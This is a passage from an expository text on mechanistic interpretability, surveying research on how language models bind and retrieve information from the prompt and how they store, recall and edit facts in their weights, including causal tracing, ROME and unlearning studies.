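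Makelov and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that the two coordinates do carry the variable and normally cancel each other out. Their argument implies that such a direction exists in every feed-forward layer between two parts of a network that communicate a variable, and it would be odd for all these layers to contain a hidden, perfectly balanced copy of the variable.

Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors, who use distributed alignment search, published a reply. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in it is that an explanation found this way is still useful because researchers can use it to predict and manipulate the model. That is a fair defence if the aim is to control the model's answers, but it doesn't support the claim that the model uses this direction to retrieve Bob's object, because on ordinary prompts the coordinate that changes the answer stays at 0.

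A simple check is to move the activations of the whole layer. In the example, b becomes (1, 0) and the answer stays the same, which casts doubt on the result for the single direction. The check isn't conclusive because other parts of a network can compensate for a change and hide a real effect. In the same task, Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the position of a name in the residual stream, where they consider the illusion less likely. Earlier work had indicated where to look, and further experiments confirmed that the model used this direction in its normal operation.

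## How do language models retrieve information from the text in front of them?

Suppose a prompt says who has what and then asks what one of the people has. The model should compute a function that takes the pairs (a₁, b₁), …, (aₙ, bₙ) and the query aₖ and returns bₖ. Researchers call the connection between the two members of a pair binding. A system that predicts text needs this function because stories, contracts and computer programs keep referring back to things they introduced earlier.

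The order of the pairs shouldn't affect the answer, just as the order of entries in a phone book doesn't change anyone's number. The function therefore doesn't depend on position, even though position plays a large part in the mechanisms that researchers have found.

### Induction heads

In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described an early and influential example, the induction head. This is an attention head that continues a sequence the text has already contained. Suppose a text mentions "Zelda Quill", each name is one token, and "Zelda" appears again later. Two heads in different layers produce the continuation:

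1. At "Quill", a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the preceding token. The vector there now represents both "Quill" and the fact that "Zelda" came before it.
2. At the second "Zelda", the induction head forms a query that matches any position preceded by "Zelda". The best match is "Quill".
3. The head copies information about "Quill" to the current position, which makes "Quill" more probable as the next token.

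The key is the preceding word, and the value is the word that followed it. The mechanism needs two layers because the later head uses keys that the earlier head prepared.

The 2021 work studied small models with only attention layers. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and co-authors reported induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The heads formed during a short phase early in training, when the models also abruptly improved at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and co-authors suggested that induction heads might account for most of this ability, which they called in-context learning. They had causal evidence for small models but mostly correlational evidence for large ones.

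Later work has narrowed this claim. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates. They disabled each kind in 12 language models and found that learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. However, many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads still explain literal copying well.

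But they don't compute the binding function on their own. In the pen-and-cup prompt, "the" comes before both "pen" and "cup", so a head that matched only the preceding word couldn't choose between them. The model also needs some record of which object is Bob's.

### Tags that mark a pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for this record in LLaMA-30b, an open language model. Their main prompts said that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with the same internal tag, which they called a binding ID. The activations at a country would then be a sum:

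activations at "France" = content of "France" + tag of the first pair

The activations at "Alice" would contain a matching tag, and the model would answer by finding the country whose tag matches the queried person's.

If this proposal is right, the activations at a country contain everything about it that matters for the answer. Feng and Steinhardt copied these activations from another prompt and kept the rest of the context fixed. The model then linked the first person to the new country, and its answer about the second person didn't change. They also altered the positional information that attention uses, so that the two names or the two countries gradually swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so the tag can't simply be a token's position in the text.

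In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average for the first country. The particular countries cancel out, leaving the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap the tags and reverse the answers.

| Intervention | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
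|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the original pairs. The last row is the most persuasive evidence, because two interventions that each ruin the answers cancel out when combined, and general damage to the network would not cancel out. Interventions that used random vectors instead of the tag differences had almost no effect.

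In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of two families, LLaMA and Pythia, and binding IDs from one task also worked in others. But on one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism, which they called direct binding. This was evidence that models bind items in more than one way.

### Following a pointer back to its content

A tag shows which items belong together, but not how the model gets from the question to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied this process using stories about what characters believe. They examined Llama-3-70B-Instruct in most detail and repeated the work on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

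A lookback is a recurring pattern in which the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside some content in the vector of an earlier token. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token where the model will need that content. Attention then matches the pointer with the address and brings the content to the later token. An induction head, by contrast, passes information about a word only to the next token and makes no second copy for the token that retrieves it.

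Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and a model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives every character, object and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second among its kind. The vector at each drink also collects the ordering IDs of its character and object. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their ordering IDs as pointers to retrieve the ordering ID of the right drink, "second". It then uses that ID as a pointer to retrieve "coffee".

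The test of the last step resembles the address test for the pen-and-cup prompt. A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the final token's vector from this story into the original. The output should be "tea" if the vector holds the answer itself, or "beer" if it holds a pointer to the first drink, even though "beer" is the right answer to neither story. Copying at layers 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer", and copying after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to follow the pointer between layers 52 and 56.

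Another experiment shows that the pointer and the address are separate. Some stories added a sentence saying whether one character could observe the other. Changing the activations at this sentence affected the model's answer only when done in layers 10 to 23, while changing those at the question and answer affected it only after layer 31. In the layers between, the model's answer changed only when both changes were made together. We would expect this if the address is in the sentence and the pointer is in the question, because changing only one leaves a pair that doesn't match.

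Ordering IDs are compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the tokens barely affects the answer, because an ordering ID can be part of a token's activations and move with them. Once the model has marked Carla as second, changing her apparent place in the text need not remove the mark.

Prakash and colleagues tested only stories that the model answered correctly, so their results explain its successes but not its errors. Each story also had only two characters and two objects. "First" and "second" are easy to distinguish, so a longer list would be a harder test of a memory that relies on order.

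### Position, word and direct pointer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Two of the models performed ten different tasks, such as saying which box an object is in or which music someone played on an instrument. The researchers compared three mechanisms that compute the same function:

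- The positional mechanism finds which group the question is about and returns the item in that group.
- The lexical mechanism keeps the word from the question and returns the item bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism first retrieves a pointer to the answer's own token, then follows the pointer.

All three normally give the same answer, so the researchers designed prompts to make the answers differ. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the source prompt into the original prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

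| Mechanism | What the copied vector contributes | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | Nothing | tea |

In Gemma-2-2b with 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answers almost by itself when it pointed to the start or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of them when it pointed to the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained many of the rest, and the answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms clustered around the position the copied vector indicated. The other models showed the same pattern, although the positional mechanism was stronger in larger Qwen models.

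The choice between the other two mechanisms depends on the answer's position in its group. The lexical mechanism dominates when the answer comes last and the reflexive one when it comes first, while an answer in the middle involves both. Position matters because attention in these models only reaches backwards, so in "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, but not the other way round. If the question is who loves tea, the model can't find "Tim" by searching for a token marked with "tea". Instead, it can store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea", retrieve the pointer when "tea" reappears in the question, and follow it.

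Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the vector copied in the reflexive mechanism already contains the answer. They changed the answer in the source prompt to "cod", a word absent from the original prompt. If the vector contained the answer, the model should have output "cod", but it didn't. The same intervention one layer later did produce "cod", so the earlier result can't be explained by the model suppressing words missing from its prompt.

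For questions that rely on the reflexive mechanism, they then blocked the question word's attention to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions that rely on the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked the question word's attention to every listed item in all layers. So the two mechanisms depend on different attention routes, and they also give different answers after an intervention.

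### Why the middle of a list causes errors

The positional mechanism fails in the middle of a list because neighbouring positions have similar representations. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained a classifier to read a group's position from the activations, it easily identified the first and last groups, but the representations of the middle groups overlapped, and they overlapped more in longer lists. This resembles the interference from overlapping keys in a matrix memory. When the model makes an error, it therefore usually retrieves an item from a nearby group rather than a random item from the list.

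The researchers combined the three mechanisms in one formula. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The score of the answer in group i is

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on the position. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref also depend on the group. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

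Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the bell curve gives the tenth of 20 groups a score of 3, the groups on either side 2.6, the next group out on each side 1.8 and all others 0. The tenth group gets only 27% of the probability. If the lexical mechanism adds 4 to its score, its share rises to 95%. The imprecise positional signal is enough to narrow the search to a few nearby groups, and a more precise signal from another mechanism picks out the right one.

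Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2b's answers after interventions and tested it on separate data. It scored 0.95 on average on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A model that put all the probability on the group indicated by position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every group equally. The 0.44 understates the role of position because that model allows no blur. A positional model with a bell curve but neither of the other mechanisms scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer stood in its group. Position explains much of the behaviour, but an accurate account also needs the other mechanisms.

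They also put filler sentences between the groups to make the prompts more natural. The pattern stayed the same up to a point, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism became weaker, and positional information was almost useless for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this might explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

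One model may therefore have three realisations of a single function. The combination could also be described as one algorithm, a weighted vote with three inputs, but that description would still have to include the differences between the inputs. They carry different information and fail in different circumstances. In Gemma-2-2b they also arise at different depths: the signals at the listed items matter in layers 6 to 12 for the reflexive mechanism and in layers 12 to 19 for the other two.

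The computational description, "return the item bound to the queried one", is correct for all three mechanisms. To predict which wrong item a model will return, we need to know which mechanism it uses. The lists in these experiments contained no repeated items, which probably made the mechanisms more likely to select the same item. If Tim appeared twice, a pointer based on the word "Tim" could match two places, while the group's position would still match only one.

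### Keeping the text or compressing it

A pointer is useful only if the content it points to is still stored when the model follows it. A transformer ensures this by keeping keys and values for every earlier token in every layer. This store grows with the text, and so does the computation needed to read it. Recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba instead read one token at a time and update a fixed-size state. The matrix memory described earlier is a simple example of such a state.

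A fixed-size state strictly limits how much a model can recall. Suppose a prompt gives a seven-digit phone number for each of n known names. There are 10^(7n) possible phone books, and a model that answers every query correctly must reach a different state for each. This requires about 23.3 bits per phone number, so a state of 100,000 values with 16 bits each can hold at most about 69,000 phone numbers. The practical limit can be far lower, as it is for the matrix memory, because the model also has to read the state.

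In 2024, Samy Jelassi and co-authors tested pretrained models on this kind of phone book. Transformers retrieved numbers much more accurately than state-space models when the book was long. Jelassi and co-authors also proved that a small transformer can copy strings far longer than a fixed-state model of similar size can hold. Some newer models combine the two designs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, has one ordinary attention layer for every three layers with a fixed-size state. Those three layers update their state using a version of the delta rule from McClelland and Rumelhart's memory model.

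Size is not the only limit on how much of a text a model's vector retains. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) measured how much survives in a single vector, the last layer's output at the last token. Badger froze each language model and trained a second network to reconstruct the whole input from this vector. The second network recovered 35% to 40% of the tokens when the input was 16 tokens of web text, but only 5% to 6% when it was 512 tokens, hardly more than the 4.67% it recovered with small untrained models.

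One vector can hold much more than this. Badger also trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. The best one replaced attention with a simpler operation, and 92% of 512 tokens could be recovered from its vector. He attributes the difference to the training objective. Predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training does little to make the model preserve the rest in a single vector.

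This is an explanation at Marr's computational level, and it fits the experiments on lookbacks. A transformer's last token doesn't need to contain the whole text if it can retrieve the relevant part from earlier tokens. Badger's result therefore doesn't show that transformers forget earlier text. The result also depends on the network used for reconstruction, since a better one might recover more.

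The missing information matters when a model has only the compressed vectors. Badger built memory models that compress each chunk of 256 tokens into one vector, and tested them by repeating a passage of 512 tokens. A model trained only on next-token prediction got 43.7% of the repeated tokens right, compared with 43.2% on ordinary text, so it gained almost nothing from having seen the passage before. When he also trained the model on copying, its accuracy rose to 86.1% on repeated passages and fell by about one percentage point on ordinary text. In this test, the model could still see the correct preceding tokens. When he hid them, accuracy was 50.6%, even with training for that version of the task.

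### Attention as a theory of human memory

Some psychologists see attention as a theory of how people retrieve words while reading. Julie Van Dyke and Richard Lewis proposed cue-based retrieval in 2003. In their theory, the current word provides cues, and the reader compares them with everything in memory at once. For example, a reader who reaches a verb such as "was complaining" has to retrieve its subject. In one of Van Dyke's experiments, people read such a verb more slowly when an earlier clause contained another subject, presumably because both nouns matched the cue.

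Attention also compares a query with many keys at once. Soo Hyun Ryu and Lewis suggested in 2021 that the spread of the attention weights could measure this competition. If the weights on m earlier words are p₁, …, pₘ, one can measure the spread as

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₘ log₂ pₘ) / log₂ m

The result is 0 when all the weight is on one word and 1 when every word has the same weight. If two of four earlier words each have half the weight, the result is 0.5.

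Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, used this measure to predict 724,883 reading times from 180 people. They compared an ordinary transformer with a Transformer Grammar, which turns each completed phrase into a single vector so that later words can attend to phrases as well as words. The measure from each model improved predictions beyond what word length, word frequency and predictability could explain. Log-likelihood rose by 96.3 with the Transformer Grammar and 35.2 with the ordinary transformer, and each explained some variation in reading times that the other did not. They concluded that people retrieve from two kinds of representation, one of phrases and one of words, with attention as the general algorithm. They explicitly placed this claim at Marr's algorithmic level.

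The results support the idea that phrases matter, but they are weaker evidence that attention is the algorithm people use. For the Transformer Grammar, a difference of one standard deviation in the measure corresponded to about 3 milliseconds of reading time, against an average of 335 milliseconds per word. A transformer also does the same amount of computation whether its attention is spread out or concentrated, so explaining the slowdown requires an added assumption about people. Interference between similar items also occurs in a matrix memory, and in almost any memory that compares cues by similarity, so the reading times favour that broad family of algorithms without identifying which one people use.

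*A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023) raises another problem. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, has 144 attention heads. If each head retrieves something, the model performs 144 retrievals per word, whereas theories of human reading allow only one or two. The heads can also differ in which nouns interfere with retrieval. In one GPT-2 head, nouns that matched a verb in number interfered but nouns that matched it in meaning did not, and another head showed the opposite pattern.

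Timkey and Linzen built a recurrent network with a single attention head and tested it on sentences such as the ungrammatical "The drawer with the handles really open". People sometimes accept such sentences because "handles" agrees with the verb. The network's attention shifted towards the wrong noun in the same conditions that misled people. But when neither noun agreed with the verb, people rejected the sentence 75% to 90% of the time, while the network gave the real subject only 53% to 56% of the attention it gave to the two nouns. Timkey and Linzen note that their network retrieves a weighted sum of many earlier words, whereas the theory of human retrieval assumes that a reader retrieves one item.

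In a more recent comparison, *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) start from the encoding specificity principle of the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson, which holds that a cue works to the extent that it overlaps with what a person encoded along with the memory. In their view, queries are the cues, keys index the memories and values hold the content. To test this, they intervened inside language models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, exchanging the keys, the values or both between pairs of prompts with different answers.

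When given the other prompt's values alone, the models gave that prompt's answer in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. When given both its keys and its values, they always gave that answer. When given its keys alone, they gave the original answer in about 30% to 40% of cases and did not switch to the other prompt's answer. Dinh and colleagues compare this last result to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when the content is intact but the person can't retrieve it.

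The architecture guarantees part of this result. Attention always returns a weighted sum of values, so when the values are swapped with those from another prompt, it can only return that prompt's content, whether or not the head functions as a memory. Swapping the keys disrupts every other use of attention too, so the lower accuracy need not be a failure of memory. The answers were also facts that the models had learned in training, so earlier layers might already have retrieved them from the weights before attention carried them to the last token.

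## Where and how do language models recall facts from their weights?

If a language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", training must have stored the answer in its weights in some form, since the prompt doesn't contain it. The model computes a function that takes a subject (the Eiffel Tower) and a relation (being in a city) and returns an attribute (Paris). Between 2020 and 2023, researchers developed an account of where in a transformer this happens. In its simplest version, particular feed-forward layers store the fact and attention retrieves it from them.

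### Two ways to find a memory in a feed-forward layer

Feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that such a layer has nearly the same formula as a key-value memory:

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)V

Here x is a token's vector, and K and V are tables of weights. The layer takes the dot product of x with each row of K, and f replaces negative results with zero. The layer then multiplies each row of V by the matching coefficient from f and adds the rows together. This resembles attention over a list, but the keys and values are fixed weights that don't depend on the prompt, and the coefficients needn't add up to 1.

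Geva and her co-authors examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer and found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the passages for each of the 160 keys. In the lower layers, a key's passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, the word a value most favoured matched the word that followed its key's top passage in only about 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

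Each of these entries has its own place in the layer, but it is a pattern in text, not a record of something like the Eiffel Tower, and a fact would have to combine many entries. A typical input activates hundreds of entries per layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer as a whole favoured a word that none of its entries favoured individually. The individual entries are still informative. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the features found by sparse autoencoders, networks trained to redescribe activations using a few active features at a time.

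One can also treat the second table, V, as a matrix memory. The key is then the whole pattern of activity across the layer's neurons, and the values of many facts are superposed in the same weights. An item is a pattern over many neurons, rather than a single neuron with its row of V as in the first description. Both descriptions give the same outputs because they describe the same multiplication.

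### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

The matrix description comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the activations that matter most in recalling a fact, using GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. The normal run records all the activations.
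2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject, here "The Eiffel Tower", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. The restored run adds the same noise but puts one activation from the normal run back in place. If "Paris" becomes more probable again, that activation carries something the model needs.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the feed-forward layers' contributions at this token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Activations at the end of the prompt also mattered in the last layers, as expected just before the model answers.

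They proposed that when the model processes "Tower", the middle feed-forward layers recall properties of the Eiffel Tower and add them to the token's vector, and attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt. To test this, they tried to rewrite a fact with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Suppose we want the model to answer "Rome". The key k\* is the layer's average pattern of activity at "Tower" over several short texts. The researchers then search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Rome" while changing its continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is a" as little as possible. The new matrix is

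Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the other keys and is used to limit interference with them. For the two overlapping keys from the earlier example, k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), C⁻¹k₁ is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with k₂ is 0, so changing the value for k₁ does not change the answer to k₂. An edit with a plain outer product would shift that answer by 60% of the change to k₁'s value. C removes the interference completely here only because there are no more keys than entries in a key.

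Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL. The methods they compared included fine-tuning, which trains one layer on the new fact, and knowledge neurons, a method by Damai Dai and colleagues that attributes each fact to a few neurons.

| Method | New answer preferred to the old one | The same for paraphrases | Similar subjects keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
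| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME also worked best when it targeted the subject's last token in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts. The results show that a feed-forward layer can store an association as an outer product and apply it to new wordings, but they are weaker evidence that the model stored "Paris" this way before the edit.

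### From "Tower" to "Paris"

The first account did not explain how the model picks the city from everything it might recall about the tower. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced the information through GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly answered queries per model.

They began by blocking attention from the prompt's final token to earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking access to the other words had its largest effect in earlier layers, where it lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. The final token therefore seems to receive the relation before it receives information about the subject.

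Converting the subject's vector into word probabilities, as if it came from the last layer, gives an indication of what it contains. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words at a subject's last token came from Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. Cancelling the early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%. The conversion is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the results of cancelling layers support the idea that feed-forward layers add associated information to the subject's vector.

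The last step is extraction. In 68.2% of queries to GPT-2 XL, the contribution of at least one attention layer to the final token gave the model's eventual answer a higher score than any other word. For feed-forward layers, this happened in 31.3% of queries. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention did more than copy the most prominent word. According to Geva and colleagues, the model enriches the subject's vector, passes the relation to the end of the prompt, and then uses the relation to extract the attribute.

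This is a more complete mechanism, but it makes the location of the fact less clear. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head linked part of the subject's name to the answer, so the head stores at least some of the association it is supposed to retrieve. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) also reports that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-type models, while attention is more important in Qwen models. The same account of the function, with subject and relation as inputs, can therefore hold for models that store their facts in different parts.

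### Several contributions to one answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that extraction in Pythia-2.8b is looser than the single operation the term suggests, which would take the relation as a query and return the matching attribute. Because the residual stream is a running sum, they could calculate how much each attention head directly raised the score of each possible answer, and how much of that increase came from the subject or the relation.

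Some attention heads attend to the subject and promote things associated with it, whatever the question. One of them promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. Other heads attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right type, largely regardless of the subject. A third group does both, and feed-forward layers further promote answers of the right type.

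Suppose we prompt a model for the Eiffel Tower's country. In a made-up example, the subject might add 2 to the scores of "France", "Paris" and "iron", while the relation adds 2 to the scores of "France", "Pakistan" and "China". If these are the only candidates, the subject or the relation alone gives "France" a probability of 31%, tied with two others. Together, they give "France" a score of 4 and a probability of 65%.

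In this example, no single component combines the subject and relation to return the country. The model outputs the country because it is in both of two overlapping sets of candidates. "The model retrieves the country" is therefore true of the whole computation, much as Smolensky described a memory fetch as a summary of many smaller operations. The additive account also predicts particular mistakes, such as an answer about the right subject but of the wrong type. The mixed heads fit this account less neatly because they favour the correct answer partly by using subject information that has already moved to the words of the relation. Chughtai and colleagues did not study that transfer rigorously, and it could involve a more selective kind of retrieval.

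### Does finding a fact show where to change it?

ROME seemed to confirm causal tracing because edits worked well, on average, in the layers where tracing found large effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that many had their largest effects outside the layers that researchers normally edit. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work better in the layers where tracing finds a strong effect for it.

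Stronger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. In layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, they went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible change at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and adding tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing came closest to being useful in a task designed to resemble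 it, in which the edited model had to give the correct answer despite a noisy subject.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough contribution towards "Rome" in layer 6 could outweigh "Paris" no matter which layers add it. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the original fact was stored there. The edit may also work through a path that the model doesn't normally use, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiments.

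Salehjahromi and colleagues, in their comparison of brains and language models, note that a strong causal effect in tracing may reveal an important step in a distributed process and need not mark the component that stores the fact. For example, restoring the vector at "Tower" might restore the information that the subject is the Eiffel Tower, which later layers need before they can retrieve facts about it. Restoring the vector would then have a strong effect even if it contained nothing about Paris. Meng and colleagues' further experiments suggest that this is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the effect of restoring the lowest layers largely disappeared when they disabled the feed-forward layers above. This is evidence that those feed-forward layers take part in recall, but it doesn't show that "Paris" is stored in one particular place.

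### What an edit leaves unchanged

If ROME replaces the model's knowledge about the tower, other answers that depend on that knowledge should change too. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found that an edit may not carry over even to synonyms. They edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia".

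Niu and colleagues also applied the knowledge neuron method to grammar. In BERT, the method identified the same neuron for every tested pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and another neuron for most pairings with "this" or "that". Yet suppressing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store patterns in how words occur, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

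The toothache result is evidence against the idea that the model looks up each fact in one place, however the fact is worded. It is weaker evidence about whether the layers store facts, because a matrix memory could hold the same content under different keys for "toothache" and "tooth pain", and an edit to one key would leave the other unchanged. Whether we call the contents "knowledge" or "word patterns" depends on how much we require an edit to affect the model's other answers. Editing a fact stated in one direction also leaves the reverse statement unchanged.

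*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tests such consequences more widely. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, but prominent editing methods often failed to update such implied facts. A simple baseline that put the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, did best. The models could therefore draw at least some of the implications, but editing the weights often didn't make them do so. Perhaps training had stored "The Eiffel Tower is in France" separately, in which case we would expect it to survive an edit to the tower's city.

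The matrix description helps explain some failures of newer methods. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can insert many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. It takes each fact's key from the subject, so two facts about the same person have nearly the same key but need different values. MEMIT-Merge (2025) reported that this conflict could reduce MEMIT's success rate to around 50%, and that computing one joint value for each subject kept it above 90%. AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) restricts each weight change to directions that barely overlap with the keys of facts to be preserved. Both methods successfully apply the mathematics of interference, which is some evidence that it describes these layers well.

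High test scores may still overstate how well editing works. Wanli Yang and co-authors found in 2025 that many tests gave models part of the correct answer as they generated it. In more realistic question answering, edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with roughly 96% in earlier tests. Researchers are also still studying how to update the facts that an edit implies, as in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

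Unlearning methods try to remove information from a model, but the model may stop giving an answer while its weights still contain the information. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. The retraining facts gave no clue to the others, yet the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The methods had apparently blocked access to most of the facts without erasing them. A model that never learned the information is harder to retrain on it. In a 2025 study, Kyle O'Brien and co-authors removed texts about biological threats before training, and the resulting models resisted extensive later training on the subject.

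A closer analysis of recall may still help with removing facts. Phillip Guo and co-authors compared ways of choosing which components to change when editing or unlearning facts. Changes to the feed-forward layers that enrich the subject held up better under new question formats and retraining than changes to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Hase and colleagues had found causal tracing a poor guide to editing, but in this comparison a hypothesis about what each component does was a useful guide, at least when success meant more than changing one answer.

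### An attempt to read the lookup itself

All these studies treat the feed-forward layers as a place where a fact somehow becomes available. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to explain how individual neurons make it available. They wanted to understand how a network stores facts in superposition, when it has more facts than neurons.

They studied how Pythia-2.8b recalls whether an athlete plays basketball, baseball or American football, using about 1,500 athletes whose sport the model could name. This narrow task has only three answers, which makes the output easy to read, but the model has to combine the parts of a name. Many people are called Michael and many are called Jordan, so the model can't determine Michael Jordan's sport from either name alone.

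In the first part of the project, which succeeded, the team found that the early layers combine the parts of an athlete's name at its last token. A few feed-forward layers then turn this combination into a vector from which a linear function can extract the athlete's sport, and later attention heads carry the result to the end of the prompt. The team removed everything the lookup didn't need, which left five feed-forward layers that take the sum of the vectors for the two parts of a name as input. On a filtered set of athletes, this reduced network gave the correct sport 86% of the time.

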